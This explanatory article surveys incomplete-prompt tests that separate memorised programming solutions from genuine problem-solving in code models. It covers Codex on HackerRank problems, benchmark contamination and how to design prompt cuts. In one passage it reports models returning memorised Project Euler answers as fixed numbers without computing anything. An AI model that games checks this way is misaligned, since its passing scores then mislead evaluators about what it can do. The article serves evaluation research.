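# Testing code models with incomplete prompts to tell memorisation from problem-solving

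## What an incomplete-prompt test is and what it tries to separate

An incomplete-prompt test checks whether a language model that writes programs has encountered a programming problem before. The tester takes a published problem, removes information that the solution depends on, and gives the model the rest. If the model still produces the expected program, the missing information may have come from its training data. Researchers use these tests because scores on public programming problems have become hard to interpret. A correct program can come from memory of the specific problem, general knowledge of algorithms, or working out the solution.

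A code model here means any language model that people use to write or repair programs. The full prompt is the problem as its publisher released it, and the incomplete prompt is the same problem with part of it removed.

### The parts of a programming problem

The first incomplete-prompt tests drew on competitive programming, in which contestants write programs to a given specification and a website grades them automatically. LeetCode, Codeforces, AtCoder and HackerRank are among the best-known sites. A short problem from LeetCode, which Doocs' *Two Sum* reproduces on a community site, has all the parts that matter:

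| Part | In Two Sum | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find the two numbers in a list that add up to a target | What the program must compute |
| Input/output specification | The program receives a list of integers, `nums`, and an integer, `target`; it returns the positions of the two numbers, in any order | How data come in and how results go out |
| Constraints | Between 2 and 10,000 numbers, each from minus one billion to one billion; exactly one valid answer; no element may serve twice | Limits and special cases |
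| Examples | For `[2,7,11,15]` and target 9, the answer is `[0,1]`; two more follow | What a correct answer looks like |
| Function name | `twoSum` | Nothing, formally, but it gives the task away |

A function name is one kind of identifier, the general word for a name in code.

The constraints can decide which method works. Comparing every pair in a list of 10,000 numbers takes up to about 50 million comparisons. A program that stores each number it has passed and checks whether the missing partner is among them needs one pass through the list. Only the examples show that positions count from 0. MATLAB Central, a site for users of the MATLAB language, has an exercise with nearly the same wording and the same list of numbers. Its expected answer is `[1, 2]`, smaller position first, so the same program can't be correct on both sites.

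So a tester might remove the examples and see whether the model still counts from 0. It probably will, and that would prove very little, since Python lists always count from 0. A deeper cut leaves only the opening words, that there is a list of integers and an integer target. Many tasks fit that description: find the target in the list, say, or count the pairs that add up to it. A model that answers with Two Sum has now supplied the objective itself. (Even this is not a wild guess, because Two Sum is problem number 1 on LeetCode.)

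Input and output formats matter more on sites where a program has to read raw lines of text. In *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, Karmakar and D'Ambros (2022) point out that the same problem could use many other input formats, and that the choice changes how the program must behave but not the underlying logic. In *Unmasking the giant*, Arefin, Heya and colleagues (2023) instead deleted the examples and constraints from 673 LeetCode problems and gave ChatGPT only the problem text.

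Deleting a section of a prompt does not always remove its information, because another section may repeat it. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) contrasts two kinds of benchmark. HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021, puts the whole task in a function's first line and a description of about 231 characters. Contest problems spread the task over several overlapping sections. Two Sum has the same kind of overlap. Its text forbids using an element twice, and its second example shows this too, because the answer for `[3,2,4]` and target 6 is `[1,2]`, the positions of 2 and 4, rather than the position of the first 3 used twice.

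### How hidden tests grade a program

A contest site grades a program by running it on a set of inputs and comparing its outputs with the known correct ones. Contestants never see these hidden tests, and neither do code models in a benchmark that works the same way. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) used about 17 tests per problem on average, and a program had to pass all of them to count as correct. Most contest sites do not publish their tests, so benchmark builders often have to write or generate substitutes.

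In the simplest set-up, the output must exactly match a stored answer. The tests therefore fix one reading of the task, including details that a sensible programmer could have settled differently. *Probeable Problems for Beginner-level Programming-with-AI Contests* (2024) includes a problem that uses the word "palindrome" and deliberately withholds the definition. Most programmers will assume it means a string that equals its own reverse, such as "racecar". The withheld definition also covers "race car" and "Racecar", so a program built on the ordinary meaning fails.

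Some problems have several right answers, so literal comparison can reject correct programs. Two Sum, for example, allows either order, so `[1,0]` is as correct as `[0,1]`. Such problems can be graded with a checker, also called a special judge, which is a small program written for one problem to test whether an output is valid. *ScaleBox* (2026) describes a judge that reads the input, the reference output and the submitted output, and runs only when the literal comparison has failed. Other benchmarks leave such problems out, including those of Jain and colleagues and *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025).

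In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1.72 million human submissions, already judged correct or incorrect, against the tests of an older dataset called CodeContests. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least nine in ten of the correct programs. The two causes were missing checkers and test inputs that broke the problems' own constraints.

Strict grading mostly helps an incomplete-prompt test. When only one convention passes and the prompt no longer states it, a pass is harder to attribute to luck. However, a program that fails may be a good answer to another reading of the remaining prompt.

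### Contamination and the trouble with high scores

Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It is difficult to prevent because developers train models on enormous amounts of public text and code, which include popular problems and many people's solutions to them. A model may then score highly because it can solve problems of that kind or because it has already seen those particular ones, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

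Publication dates offer one way to tell memorisation from problem-solving, because a problem that appeared after a model's training data were collected cannot be in those data. Jain and colleagues sorted contest problems by date and found that DeepSeek's model did markedly worse on LeetCode problems from after August 2023, and GPT-4o on those from November 2023 onwards, close to its stated cutoff. Arefin and colleagues found the same pattern with full prompts. GPT-4 solved 66.8% of algorithm problems from before September 2021 but 23.1% of later ones, and GPT-3.5 fell from 51.9% to 10.6%. Greater difficulty seems to explain only a small part of the drop, since the share of human submissions that LeetCode accepted fell only from 49.4% to 44.0%. The drop still does not show whether the models had stored the old problems word for word or only learned the kinds of method those problems call for.

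*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) a few solved examples and one benchmark problem, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some wrote out the next problems in the benchmark, which were not in the prompt. The researchers counted a problem as leaked only when its full text and full reference program both matched, apart from capitals and spacing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96.3% of HumanEval and reproduced the misspelling "examble" in one problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1%.

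They then recomputed the scores with every leaked problem marked wrong. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66. The second score is a lower bound rather than an estimate of the model's ability, because a model that can recite a problem may also be able to solve it, and HumanEval's problems are easy. But the original 100 was weak evidence of that ability, since almost all of it came from problems that the model could have copied.

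### Three sources of a correct program

*Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) distinguishes three cases. The usual choice between memorisation and reasoning leaves out the most common one.

Reciting, or verbatim recall, means reproducing a stored text more or less word for word, so the program is correct only because the stored one was. Retrieving, or retrieval of a known method, means rebuilding a correct version of a familiar algorithm from general knowledge, possibly in a form the model never saw. Synthesising, or problem-solving, means reasoning from the stated requirements to a program whose logic the model has not met in that exact form. Recitation fails when there is no stored text to reproduce, retrieval gets worse as the form of the task moves away from what was common in training, and problem-solving may fail when the problem is truly new.

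Their opening example is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. It keeps a provisional distance for every point, then repeatedly takes the nearest unprocessed point and checks whether going through it shortens the route to each of its neighbours.

There is no point where memory stops and reasoning starts, as variations on a shortest-route program show. A model that prints a well-known textbook version, comments included, is recalling it verbatim. If it changes the variable names, most people would still call it copying. If it writes the program in Rust, for a network that arrives in an unusual format, it has to get the function of each line right, and "retrieval" seems the better word. Now suppose the traveller can use one road for free. A standard trick is to run the algorithm on two copies of the network, one for before the free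 ride and one for after. A model that does not know the trick must work it out, and will then write the same familiar loop as everyone else. A puzzle about pouring water between jugs at the least cost is even further from verbatim recall, because it never mentions a network and the main difficulty is seeing that it is a shortest-route problem.

A model can be influenced by solutions it has seen without copying them exactly, so a search for exact copies could miss that influence. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, trained the model DeepSeek-Coder on a quarter of the samples from two benchmarks and compared its programs for two of those samples before and after training. The later programs resembled the reference solutions more closely but did not always reproduce them, and one of the two was still wrong.

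Maveli and colleagues built a benchmark, AlgoREval, to measure only retrieval. It has 599 problems on 77 classical algorithms, in seven programming languages, and the prompt names the algorithm. For network problems, they also varied the format, using representations such as a list of connections or a table with a row and a column for every point. The 13 open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) passed 41.2% on average, ranging from 12.9% to 88.0%. These were small models, of 7 to 34 billion parameters where the size is known, and stronger ones would surely score higher. More tellingly, the same model's pass rate on the same algorithm fell by more than ten percentage points when the format changed from the list to the table, so a model that can write Dijkstra's algorithm for one format may not be able to write it for another.

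The researchers compared programs that different models wrote for the same problem. No two matched word for word, but about 80% of the pairs shared an underlying approach, which the researchers take as a sign of retrieval. The lack of word-for-word matches doesn't rule out recitation, since two models could each be reciting a different source. Only a comparison with the training data would detect that.

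A further experiment separated the algorithm's name from its description. Using six less common algorithms, the researchers gave gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a correct description with the right name, a wrong name, an invented name or no name. The model succeeded 85 to 92% of the time in all four cases. When the name was right but one rule in the description was altered, success at the true algorithm fell to 13%. The model was evidently following the description rather than recalling a stored program from the name. This does not show that it derived the program, because methods such as finding the longest path in a tree appear in many textbooks. Maveli and colleagues concede that output alone cannot fully separate retrieval from synthesis.

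### The basic inference

An incomplete-prompt test gives a code model a prompt that lacks information the expected solution needs. If the model's program contains the missing information anyway, it came either from the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model learned in training) or from a guess.

A case from Qin and colleagues shows how the inference works and where it is weak. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for models that act as agents, calls for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, but nothing in the task gives the voices' ranges. When the researchers had Kimi-K3.1-Pro list its instructions, the list included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. The model might have come close by guessing, since harmony textbooks print conventional ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass. A comparison with an earlier model, Kimi-K3, makes guessing less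 plausible as a general explanation. Over 66 tasks, an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the newer model's lists for 34 tasks and in the older model's for 6, and it is hard to see why ordinary guessing would improve that much between versions.

Arefin and colleagues also acknowledged in 2023 that a model that succeeds on an incomplete problem may have memorised it, or may be clever enough to fill the gap. How strongly a success suggests memorisation therefore depends on the guess rate, which is how often a model that had never seen the problem would supply the missing piece correctly. Saying that the missing piece came from "the weights" is also imprecise, because the weights hold general habits, such as counting from 0, as well as particular texts. A model might also recall what a problem asks for and still work out the program by itself. The experiments that follow, from Codex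 in 2022 to the software-repair audits of 2026, test how far the inference from success to memorisation holds.

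## The first full experiment: Codex on HackerRank problems

Researchers first ran a full set of incomplete-prompt tests on a code model in 2022. Karmakar and D'Ambros, with Julian Aron Prenner and Romain Robbes, took 115 Python problems from HackerRank and gave them to Codex, a model that OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on public code. They then removed or changed parts of the problems and looked at what Codex wrote. (OpenAI has since reused the name for newer models such as gpt-5.3-codex. "Codex" here means the original one.)

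These problems may well have been in Codex's training data. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reported that OpenAI collected the data in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because they knew that GitHub already held solutions to public programming problems. They also trained a variant, Codex-S, partly on 10,000 problems from popular contest and interview-preparation sites. It is unclear whether the version in the HackerRank experiment, code-davinci-001, had this extra training. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), researchers who used the same version noted that its training data were unknown and that they could not rule out leakage.

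### How the researchers ran the tests

The 115 problems come from HackerRank's list for testing people's Python skills. Many are short exercises on one feature of the language, and their pages often open with a short lesson on it. The researchers left the lessons out where they could, so even their "full" prompts were somewhat shorter than the originals. They kept the objective and, where needed, the input/output specification and examples.

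The researchers gave Codex each prompt as a docstring, the explanatory text at the top of a Python function or file. Chen and colleagues had used the same layout for the contest problems in Codex-S's training. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to 0. At that setting the model always picks the most likely next word, so running a prompt again would usually produce the same program. They submitted each program to HackerRank, which ran its own hidden tests.

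Given the full prompts, Codex solved 111 of the 115 problems on the first attempt and all 115 within three attempts at varying temperatures. The paper calls this second setting "few-shot", though the term usually means that the prompt contains solved examples.

| Prompt | Problems | Passed | What the researchers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 115 | 111 at the first attempt, 115 within three | High |
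| Input/output specification removed | 100 | 84 (84%) | Low |
| Only the first sentence, with no objective | 88 | 33 (38%) | Low |
| Objective changed | 20 | 3 (15%) | High |

The expectations are for a model that works from the prompt instead of from memory. Such a model should do well when the prompt is complete, including when it describes a new variant, and badly when something essential is missing. Codex did roughly the reverse. 111 is a better baseline than 115 for comparisons with the lower rows, because the altered prompts seem to have had only one attempt each.

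### Removing the input/output specification

This condition excluded 15 problems because passing them would not have helped distinguish memorisation from problem-solving. Nine had no specification, constraints or examples to remove, and the other six were so straightforward that a programmer would not need these details. For the remaining 100, the researchers gave Codex only the problem statement, and 84 of its programs matched the original specification.

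The researchers concluded too quickly that Codex was reproducing code it had seen, on the grounds that it had no other way to know the format. Codex may instead have learned HackerRank's conventions. For example, the first line of input gives the number of students in one of the site's Python exercises and the number of elements in a set in another. A model trained on thousands of HackerRank solutions might start with a count for any problem that looked like HackerRank's, including one that wasn't in its training data.

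The same two exercises also have details that do not follow from common conventions. In the set exercise, each operation takes up two lines, the first with the operation's name and the length of a list, the second with the list itself. A program that expects the name on a line of its own will crash. So the total of 84 passes probably combines some that Codex could have achieved by guessing from convention with others that would be very hard to explain unless it had seen the original problem, without showing how many there are of each.

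### Problem 57: one sentence about a spreadsheet

The next condition removed far more, leaving Codex with only the first sentence of each problem and no objective, specification, constraints or examples.

Their main example is problem 57. *Collections.namedtuple() in Python* (2021), a post on a coding blog, reproduces its published text. Dr. John Wesley has a spreadsheet of students, and the program must compute their average mark and print it to two decimal places. The first line of input is the number of students. The second lists the column names (ID, MARKS, CLASS and NAME) in any order, and one line per student follows. In the first sample, the marks are 97, 50, 91, 72 and 80, and the correct output is `78.00`.

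The only information in the incomplete prompt was that Dr. Wesley has a spreadsheet of students' IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program that read the data in HackerRank's format, computed the average mark and passed all the tests. The researchers wrote that "Codex is clearly memorizing".

The average is a reasonable guess, since marks are the only column where arithmetic makes much sense, though finding the highest mark or ranking the students would be reasonable too. The input format is much harder to guess. A programmer told about a spreadsheet would probably open a file, but HackerRank supplies the table as lines of text. The column order also varies. In the second sample, MARKS comes first and CLASS second, so a program that always used the second column would pass the first sample but report an average of 3.80 instead of 81.00 on the second.

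Solutions to the exercise had been public for years. A GitHub user, amka (2016), posted one, *Hackerrank namedtuple challenge*, on the site's snippet-sharing service four years before OpenAI collected the training data, though it is unknown whether the data included it. The prompt also kept the name "Dr. John Wesley", which does not affect the calculation but identifies the exercise. Changing the name would have been an easy way to test how much the result depended on it.

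### The other first sentences

The first sentence reveals the objective in 27 of the 115 problems. Problem 41, for example, begins by asking for a complex number to be converted to polar coordinates, and problem 96 begins by asking for the maximum level of nesting in an XML document (a text file with labelled sections inside one another). Most of these problems would still need a specification or an explanation to be solved properly, but the researchers gave Codex the benefit of the doubt and excluded all 27. This was sensible, because success on them might have reflected ordinary competence.

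Codex produced complete and valid solutions to 33 of the remaining 88 problems. The programs matched the original input/output specifications, and the researchers also found matching comments and stub code, the starter code that HackerRank provides in the editor.

The comments and stub code are both useful clues, but they are not equally strong evidence. Posted solutions to HackerRank exercises often still contain the site's standard comment marking where to enter code, so Codex could have learned to put it at the top of anything that resembled a HackerRank exercise. Stub code written for one exercise, with its own function names, would be much better evidence that Codex had seen that exercise. The researchers do not give separate counts for the two.

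The 55 failures are also hard to interpret, because some first sentences barely narrow down the task. One exercise begins by giving a set A and a number of other sets, and a model could have memorised that exercise and still continue with a different one.

### Problem 32: a product that came out as a sum

In the last condition, the researchers left the problem complete and changed only its objective, to see whether Codex would follow the new instruction.

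Problem 32 appears to be HackerRank's exercise Set Mutations. *Set Mutations in python* (2020) reproduces its text. The program reads a set of numbers, applies a series of operations that add or remove elements, and prints the sum of the final set. In the published sample, the final set is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, so the answer is 38. The researchers replaced the sum with the product, which makes the answer 51,840 and requires changing only the end of the program. Codex solved the original problem, but when the researchers gave it the variant, it returned the same program, which prints the sum.

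A lucky guess could explain at least part of the result on problem 57, but not this one, because Codex wrote a sum after the prompt had asked for a product. Codex must have had a strong bias towards the old program's sum, but a model with no memory of Set Mutations might make the same mistake. Programs that process a list of numbers end in a sum far more often than in a product, and Python has a built-in function for sums, while a product takes an import or a short loop.

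The researchers found 20 problems that were easy to vary like this, and Codex solved only 3 of the variants. The small sample matters little, because a standard 95% interval around 3 of 20 runs from about 3% to 38%, far below the 96% on the full prompts. A more serious problem is that the researchers say the failed programs "often" solved the original task but give no count. They also do not explain how they graded the variants. HackerRank's own tests would not have worked, since they would reject a correct product and accept the old sum.

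A later experiment suggests that the missing count matters. In *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023) reversed the objectives of three beginners' problems from a Japanese site, Aizu Online Judge. One changed from ascending to descending order. The researchers had a newer version of Codex, code-davinci-002, write 20 programs for each problem, then read them all themselves. The share that passed fell from 49% to 25%, a drop that resembles the HackerRank result. But 72% of the programs took a correct approach to the new task, and many of those failed because of small errors such as a missing space or an unnecessary line of output. The researchers report only five of the 60 programs as ignoring the change and solving the original problem.

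The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Shirafuji and colleagues used a newer model and a temperature of 0.8, which gives more varied programs. Still, a model can fail a changed problem without reciting the old answer, so the 17 failures on HackerRank may well be a mixture of recited answers and other errors.

### Templates with mutation points

Writing variants by hand is slow, and each new variant needs its own tests. Karmakar and D'Ambros therefore proposed a benchmark of problem templates, in which some words are replaced by slots, called mutation points, that can take different values. For example, one template describes a function that doubles every character of one kind in a text and triples every character of another kind. The two kinds are mutation points, with values such as "letter", "number" and "question mark".

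A computer can fill in every combination and produce hundreds of variants from one problem. To grade the model's programs, the researchers write one correct reference program, or oracle, that accepts the same values. They run the model's program and the oracle on the same inputs and compare the outputs. They also calculate a success rate for each value across all the variants that contain it. If the model fails most variants with "question mark" in the first slot, whatever is in the second, that value is probably the cause.

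The researchers had prepared just over ten such templates, with up to eight mutation points each and up to 250 variants for a single problem, and they describe the results for three:

- **Binary operators.** The original HumanEval problem is to write XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 when they differ. Codex solved it, but failed when the operator was NAND (0 only when both bits are 1), XNOR (the opposite of XOR) or XAND.
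- **Fizz Buzz.** In this well-known interview exercise, a program goes through a range of numbers and checks whether each is divisible by 3 or 5. The template varied the two divisors and wrote them either as digits or as words. Codex solved almost all combinations, but sometimes read "twenty-three" as the subtraction 2 minus 3.
- **Hashing.** Codex had to encode a text with a named hash algorithm, such as MD5 or SHA1, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. It solved 67% of the variants.

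These results are evidence of brittleness more than memorisation. The binary-operator problem comes from HumanEval, which OpenAI kept out of the training data, so memorisation of that problem is an unlikely explanation for Codex's success with XOR. Codex probably succeeded because XOR is much more common in ordinary code than NAND or XNOR. Misreading "twenty-three" is a mistake in understanding English.

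Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson (2023) built *Turbulence*, a much larger benchmark based on the same principle. They wrote 60 templates from scratch, made 100 variants of each and asked every model five times per variant. GPT-4, the best of the five models, passed between 82% and 85% of the time, depending on the temperature. When a model solved nearly all the variants of a template, the ones it failed were often edge cases, such as a range that started at 0 or contained a single position. Since the templates were new, these failures are unlikely to come from reciting a published solution, so a drop between one variant and the next can have causes other than memorisation.

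### Which of the four conditions is strongest

The first-sentence condition gives the best evidence of recall. To pass HackerRank's hidden tests, Codex had to supply the objective, the input format and the output format. The researchers had already excluded the problems whose first sentence revealed the task, and 88 is a reasonable number. The 84% in the specification condition looks more impressive, but those prompts still contained the objective, and Codex could have inferred some of the missing details from HackerRank's usual conventions. The changed-objective condition could have given the strongest evidence, because guessing cannot explain a program that contradicts its prompt, but the researchers did not report how many of the 17 failures repeated the original solution.

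The study has no baseline to show how many of the 33 successes could have been guesses. The researchers did not test Codex on new HackerRank-style problems that it could not have seen, or ask human programmers to guess the rest of a problem from its first sentence. Without either guess rate, 38% is an upper limit on the share of problems for which success required recall, and the true share could be much lower. It is hard to believe, though, that guessing alone explains a case like problem 57, with its movable columns.

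The choice of site can also affect the result. HackerRank's Python exercises are a worst case for contamination because bloggers and GitHub users have copied them so many times. *DS-1000* (2022) built a benchmark from data-science problems on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. When it altered problems so that the correct solution changed, code-davinci-002's performance dropped by 9.0%. The drop was much larger on numpy-100, a set of exercises that appears all over the internet. *DS-1000* suggests that the model may have memorised some Stack Overflow solutions too, but that the effect was weaker because there were fewer copies.

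*An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) shows the same pattern in three inexpensive models on Project Euler, a numbered series of mathematical programming problems. The models sometimes wrote programs that returned a fixed number without calculating anything. For problems 1 to 100, which people discuss widely online, that number was the published answer 44.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% from problem 401 onwards. So the 38% from HackerRank should not be read as a rate for programming problems in general, or even for Codex on less popular ones.

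The researchers also inferred copying mostly from Codex's behaviour, although they could have compared its programs with solutions that people had posted. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole codebases from a specification, makes a similar comparison. It measures the share of 12-token sequences in a model's code that also occur in the public original (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a symbol). For Claude Fable 5, this share was above half in 30 of 186 tasks. High overlap was far from a guarantee that the code worked, so pass rates and text comparisons measure different things.

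Repeating the HackerRank study with the original model has become difficult. OpenAI said it would end support for the Codex models, including code-davinci-001, on 23 March 2023, according to a notice reproduced in *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on the company's forum. After complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that researchers would keep access, The Decoder reported. Even without the original model, others can give the same prompts to newer models and search Codex's old programs for copied text, because Karmakar and D'Ambros published the prompts and solutions as runnable scripts.

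## Choosing what to remove from a programming task

The HackerRank results were hard to interpret because some of the missing details were easy to guess and others were not. Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by removing something that a competent programmer who has never seen the problem (a "stranger" from here on) could not work out. The remaining text should still be familiar enough for a model that has memorised the problem to recognise it.

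### Making the cut

1. List every fact that the expected program depends on, and mark every place where the prompt gives it away. Include the examples, the title and the starter code.
2. Choose one fact and write the program that a stranger would write without it. If that program is correct anyway, choose another fact.
3. Delete the fact from every place on the list.
4. Run the stranger's program on the hidden tests. It should fail at least one. If it passes them all, a model could also pass without the missing fact.
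5. Leave the remaining words alone. A reworded prompt may no longer resemble the published problem closely enough to trigger a memory of it.

### An invented problem, one part at a time

The following problem is invented, so no model can have memorised it.

> **The Last Big Night**
>
> A lighthouse keeper records how many ships pass each night. A night is big if more ships passed than on all earlier nights combined. Print the number of the last big night, where the earliest night is number 1. Night 1 is never big. If there was no big night, print NONE.
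>
> *Input:* The first line gives the number of nights, n. The second gives the n counts, latest night first.
>
> *Constraints:* n is at most 200,000, and each count is between 0 and 1,000,000.
>
> *Examples:* For the counts `4 15 2 6 1 3`, the answer is 5. For `4 2 5`, it is NONE.
>
> *Starter code:* an empty function called `last_big_night`.

In the first example, the counts from the earliest night are 3, 1, 6, 2, 15 and 4. Night 5 is the last big night, because its 15 ships are more than the 12 that passed on the four earlier nights combined.

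The table shows what someone who had never seen the problem could still do after each part of the task is removed, and how strongly a pass would suggest memorisation if the problem had been public for years.

| Removed | What a stranger would probably do | Value of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both examples | Write the correct program, since the text covers everything in them | None |
| Size limits | Write the correct program, because keeping a running total is the natural method | Almost none |
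| "Night 1 is never big", and the second example | Count night 1 as big, because the total before it is 0 | Fairly high |
| "Print NONE", and the second example | Print -1, or perhaps 0 | High |
| Input format, and both examples | Expect n first, but read the counts from the earliest night | High |
| Objective, special-case rules, examples, title and function name | Print the total, the average or the busiest night | Very high |
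| Title and function name only | Write the correct program | None |

The rule about night 1 shows why the tester should try the stranger's program on the hidden tests. Counting night 1 as big changes the answer only when no later night is big. If every hidden test included a later big night, the wrong program would pass them all.

If the problem had asked for -1 instead of NONE, a model that printed -1 without the instruction would have shown only that it knew a convention. Programmers use -1 so often to mean "nothing found" that many strangers would print it too. Few strangers would print NONE in capitals, so NONE is much better evidence that the model has seen the problem. But Python has a built-in value called None, so a stranger's program might print `None`, and a checker that ignores capitals would accept it. An arbitrary word such as FOG would avoid this. Testers who work with published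 problems can't choose the word, but they can look for problems with equally odd details.

Models seem to supply conventional details more readily than unusual ones. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Prompts Don't Say*, using tasks other than code generation, such as explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They wrote 20 requirements for each task, put half of them in each prompt, and checked whether three models also met the rest. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for those that apply under particular conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. The special-case rules of a programming problem are closer to the second group, so they are usually a better choice for removal than the output format. There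 are exceptions, because some special-case rules are conventional too, and a model may guess that it should print -1 when no answer exists.

An arbitrary detail can be strong evidence of memorisation. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) compared versions of a model from before and after it trained on a particular collection of code. Both versions received the first line of a function and the code above it, but no description of what the function should do. One function in the collection contained fixed values for particular cities, which no model could derive from the first line by reasoning. The later version wrote a function that looked quite different from the original but behaved the same on 80% of the test inputs, while the earlier version's function matched on none. Such cases were uncommon, at 1.0% to 3.4% of functions for the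 largest model, depending on the dataset and programming language.

### Size limits hint at the algorithm

Leaving size limits in a task can hint at the solution, because experienced contestants read them as clues. The setter usually chooses limits that let the intended method finish in time and make slower ones fail. *Boundaries for algorithm analysis*, a page of notes on contest programming, gives rules of thumb for a time limit of one second. In that time, a program can try every subset of up to 20 items or compare every pair among up to 5,000, but with up to a million it can do little more than sort the data or go through them once.

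In The Last Big Night, adding up all the earlier counts again for every night would take about 20 billion additions, while keeping a running total takes at most 200,000. The limit on n therefore rules out the slow method, even for someone who doesn't know what a big night is. A tester who removes the objective should also remove the size limits, because they still indicate roughly how much work the solution does.

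Removing only the size limits rarely makes a good test, because a model may write the fast program by default. For Two Sum, for instance, the one-pass method is so well known that a model might use it even for a list of ten numbers.

### How removed information leaks back

The second example in The Last Big Night reveals both the word NONE and the rule that night 1 can't count. In `4 2 5`, the earliest night had 5 ships and neither later night was big, so the answer would be 1 if night 1 could count. The first example reveals the order of the counts, because a program that took the first number in `4 15 2 6 1 3` as the earliest night's count would print 2 instead of 5.

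A reader can also infer a deleted sentence from those that remain. If the tester deletes only "Night 1 is never big", a careful reader may notice that the special output for having no big night would now be needed only if no ships had ever passed. A special output for that case alone would be odd, so the reader may suspect that a rule is missing.

Published experiments have the same problem. For *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, researchers at the University of Luxembourg removed single constraints from benchmark problems. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. They deleted "distinct positive". As worded, the task then has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum as low as anyone likes. But the prompt still had an example with n = 5, k = 4 and the answer 18, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5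 + 6. A model could recover the missing words from this example without any memory of the problem. In another problem, about roads between cities, they deleted the upper limit on road lengths, but one of the examples still included a note to "beware overflow", which happens when a number is too large for the space a program has set aside for it.

### Names as clues

A title or function name can help a model in two ways. It can describe the task, which would also help someone who had never seen the problem, and it can trigger recall of a particular published solution. If a model does worse after a tester changes the name, the loss of either kind of help may be the cause.

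Some function names describe nearly the whole task. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) wrote up to 41 prompts of increasing detail for each problem in three sets. The shortest contained only the function's signature (its first line, with its name and inputs) and any supporting code. With these shortest prompts, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small open model, solved 48.3% of a set of 60 parallel-computing tasks but only 28.0% of HumanEval, even though it did much better on HumanEval when given the original descriptions (86.6%, against 66.7% on the parallel tasks).

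This is probably because many of the parallel-computing functions are named after standard methods, such as `prefixSum`, for a list of running totals, and `ifft`, short for "inverse fast Fourier transform". A programmer in the field could write either function from its name. The 48.3% therefore reflects a high guess rate at least as much as memory.

Zi and colleagues also measured how quickly performance recovered as the prompts became longer. On HumanEval, the same model scored 79.9% with 50-word summaries and 86.0% with 100-word summaries, about the same as with the original descriptions. On the parallel tasks, it scored 80.0% with 200-word summaries and 96.7% with full step-by-step descriptions. GPT-4.1 could see the reference solution when it wrote those descriptions, and the summaries were based on them. Even a short summary could therefore contain a decisive hint that was absent from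 the original prompt, so a tester can't assume that a shorter prompt reveals less.

Names affect a model's accuracy even when it sees the complete program. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham et al., 2025) asked models to predict a program's output, then changed the names without changing what the program did. Accuracy on contest programs from LiveCodeBench fell from 85.4% to 71.2%. The paper attributes the drop to names acting as cues for memorised patterns. This is plausible, but people would also make more mistakes with the replacement names, which included medical terms, long strings of nearly identical characters, and misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up.

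The Luxembourg researchers used HumanEval to separate the effect of a function's name from that of its description. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 95.7% of the original problems, 96.3% when they made the description's wording vaguer but kept the function's name, and 89.0% when they also made the name vaguer. For the much smaller DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, changing the wording lowered the score by 3.1 percentage points, and changing the name lowered it by another 9.1. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did equally well with either name, and CodeLlama-34B did slightly better with the vaguer names.

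For an incomplete-prompt test, the simplest solution is to run each prompt twice, once with the original name and once with a neutral one. The model is most likely to recall a memorised solution when it sees the original name, so comparing the two results shows how much the first depended on that name.

### Incomplete descriptions of short problems

In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) tested incomplete descriptions on a larger scale. They used HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems for beginners. They had GPT-4 write incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory versions of each description. Five reviewers checked the results and judged that 93% had the intended flaw, and the researchers corrected the others by hand. They then tested seven models and graded the programs with the original tests.

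| Share passed | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 38.6% | 10.4% | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP | 50.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 14.7% |

The contradictory column is the least useful for detecting memorisation. Some of those prompts asked for a different result, such as a length as text instead of a number, so a model that followed the prompt could fail the original tests.

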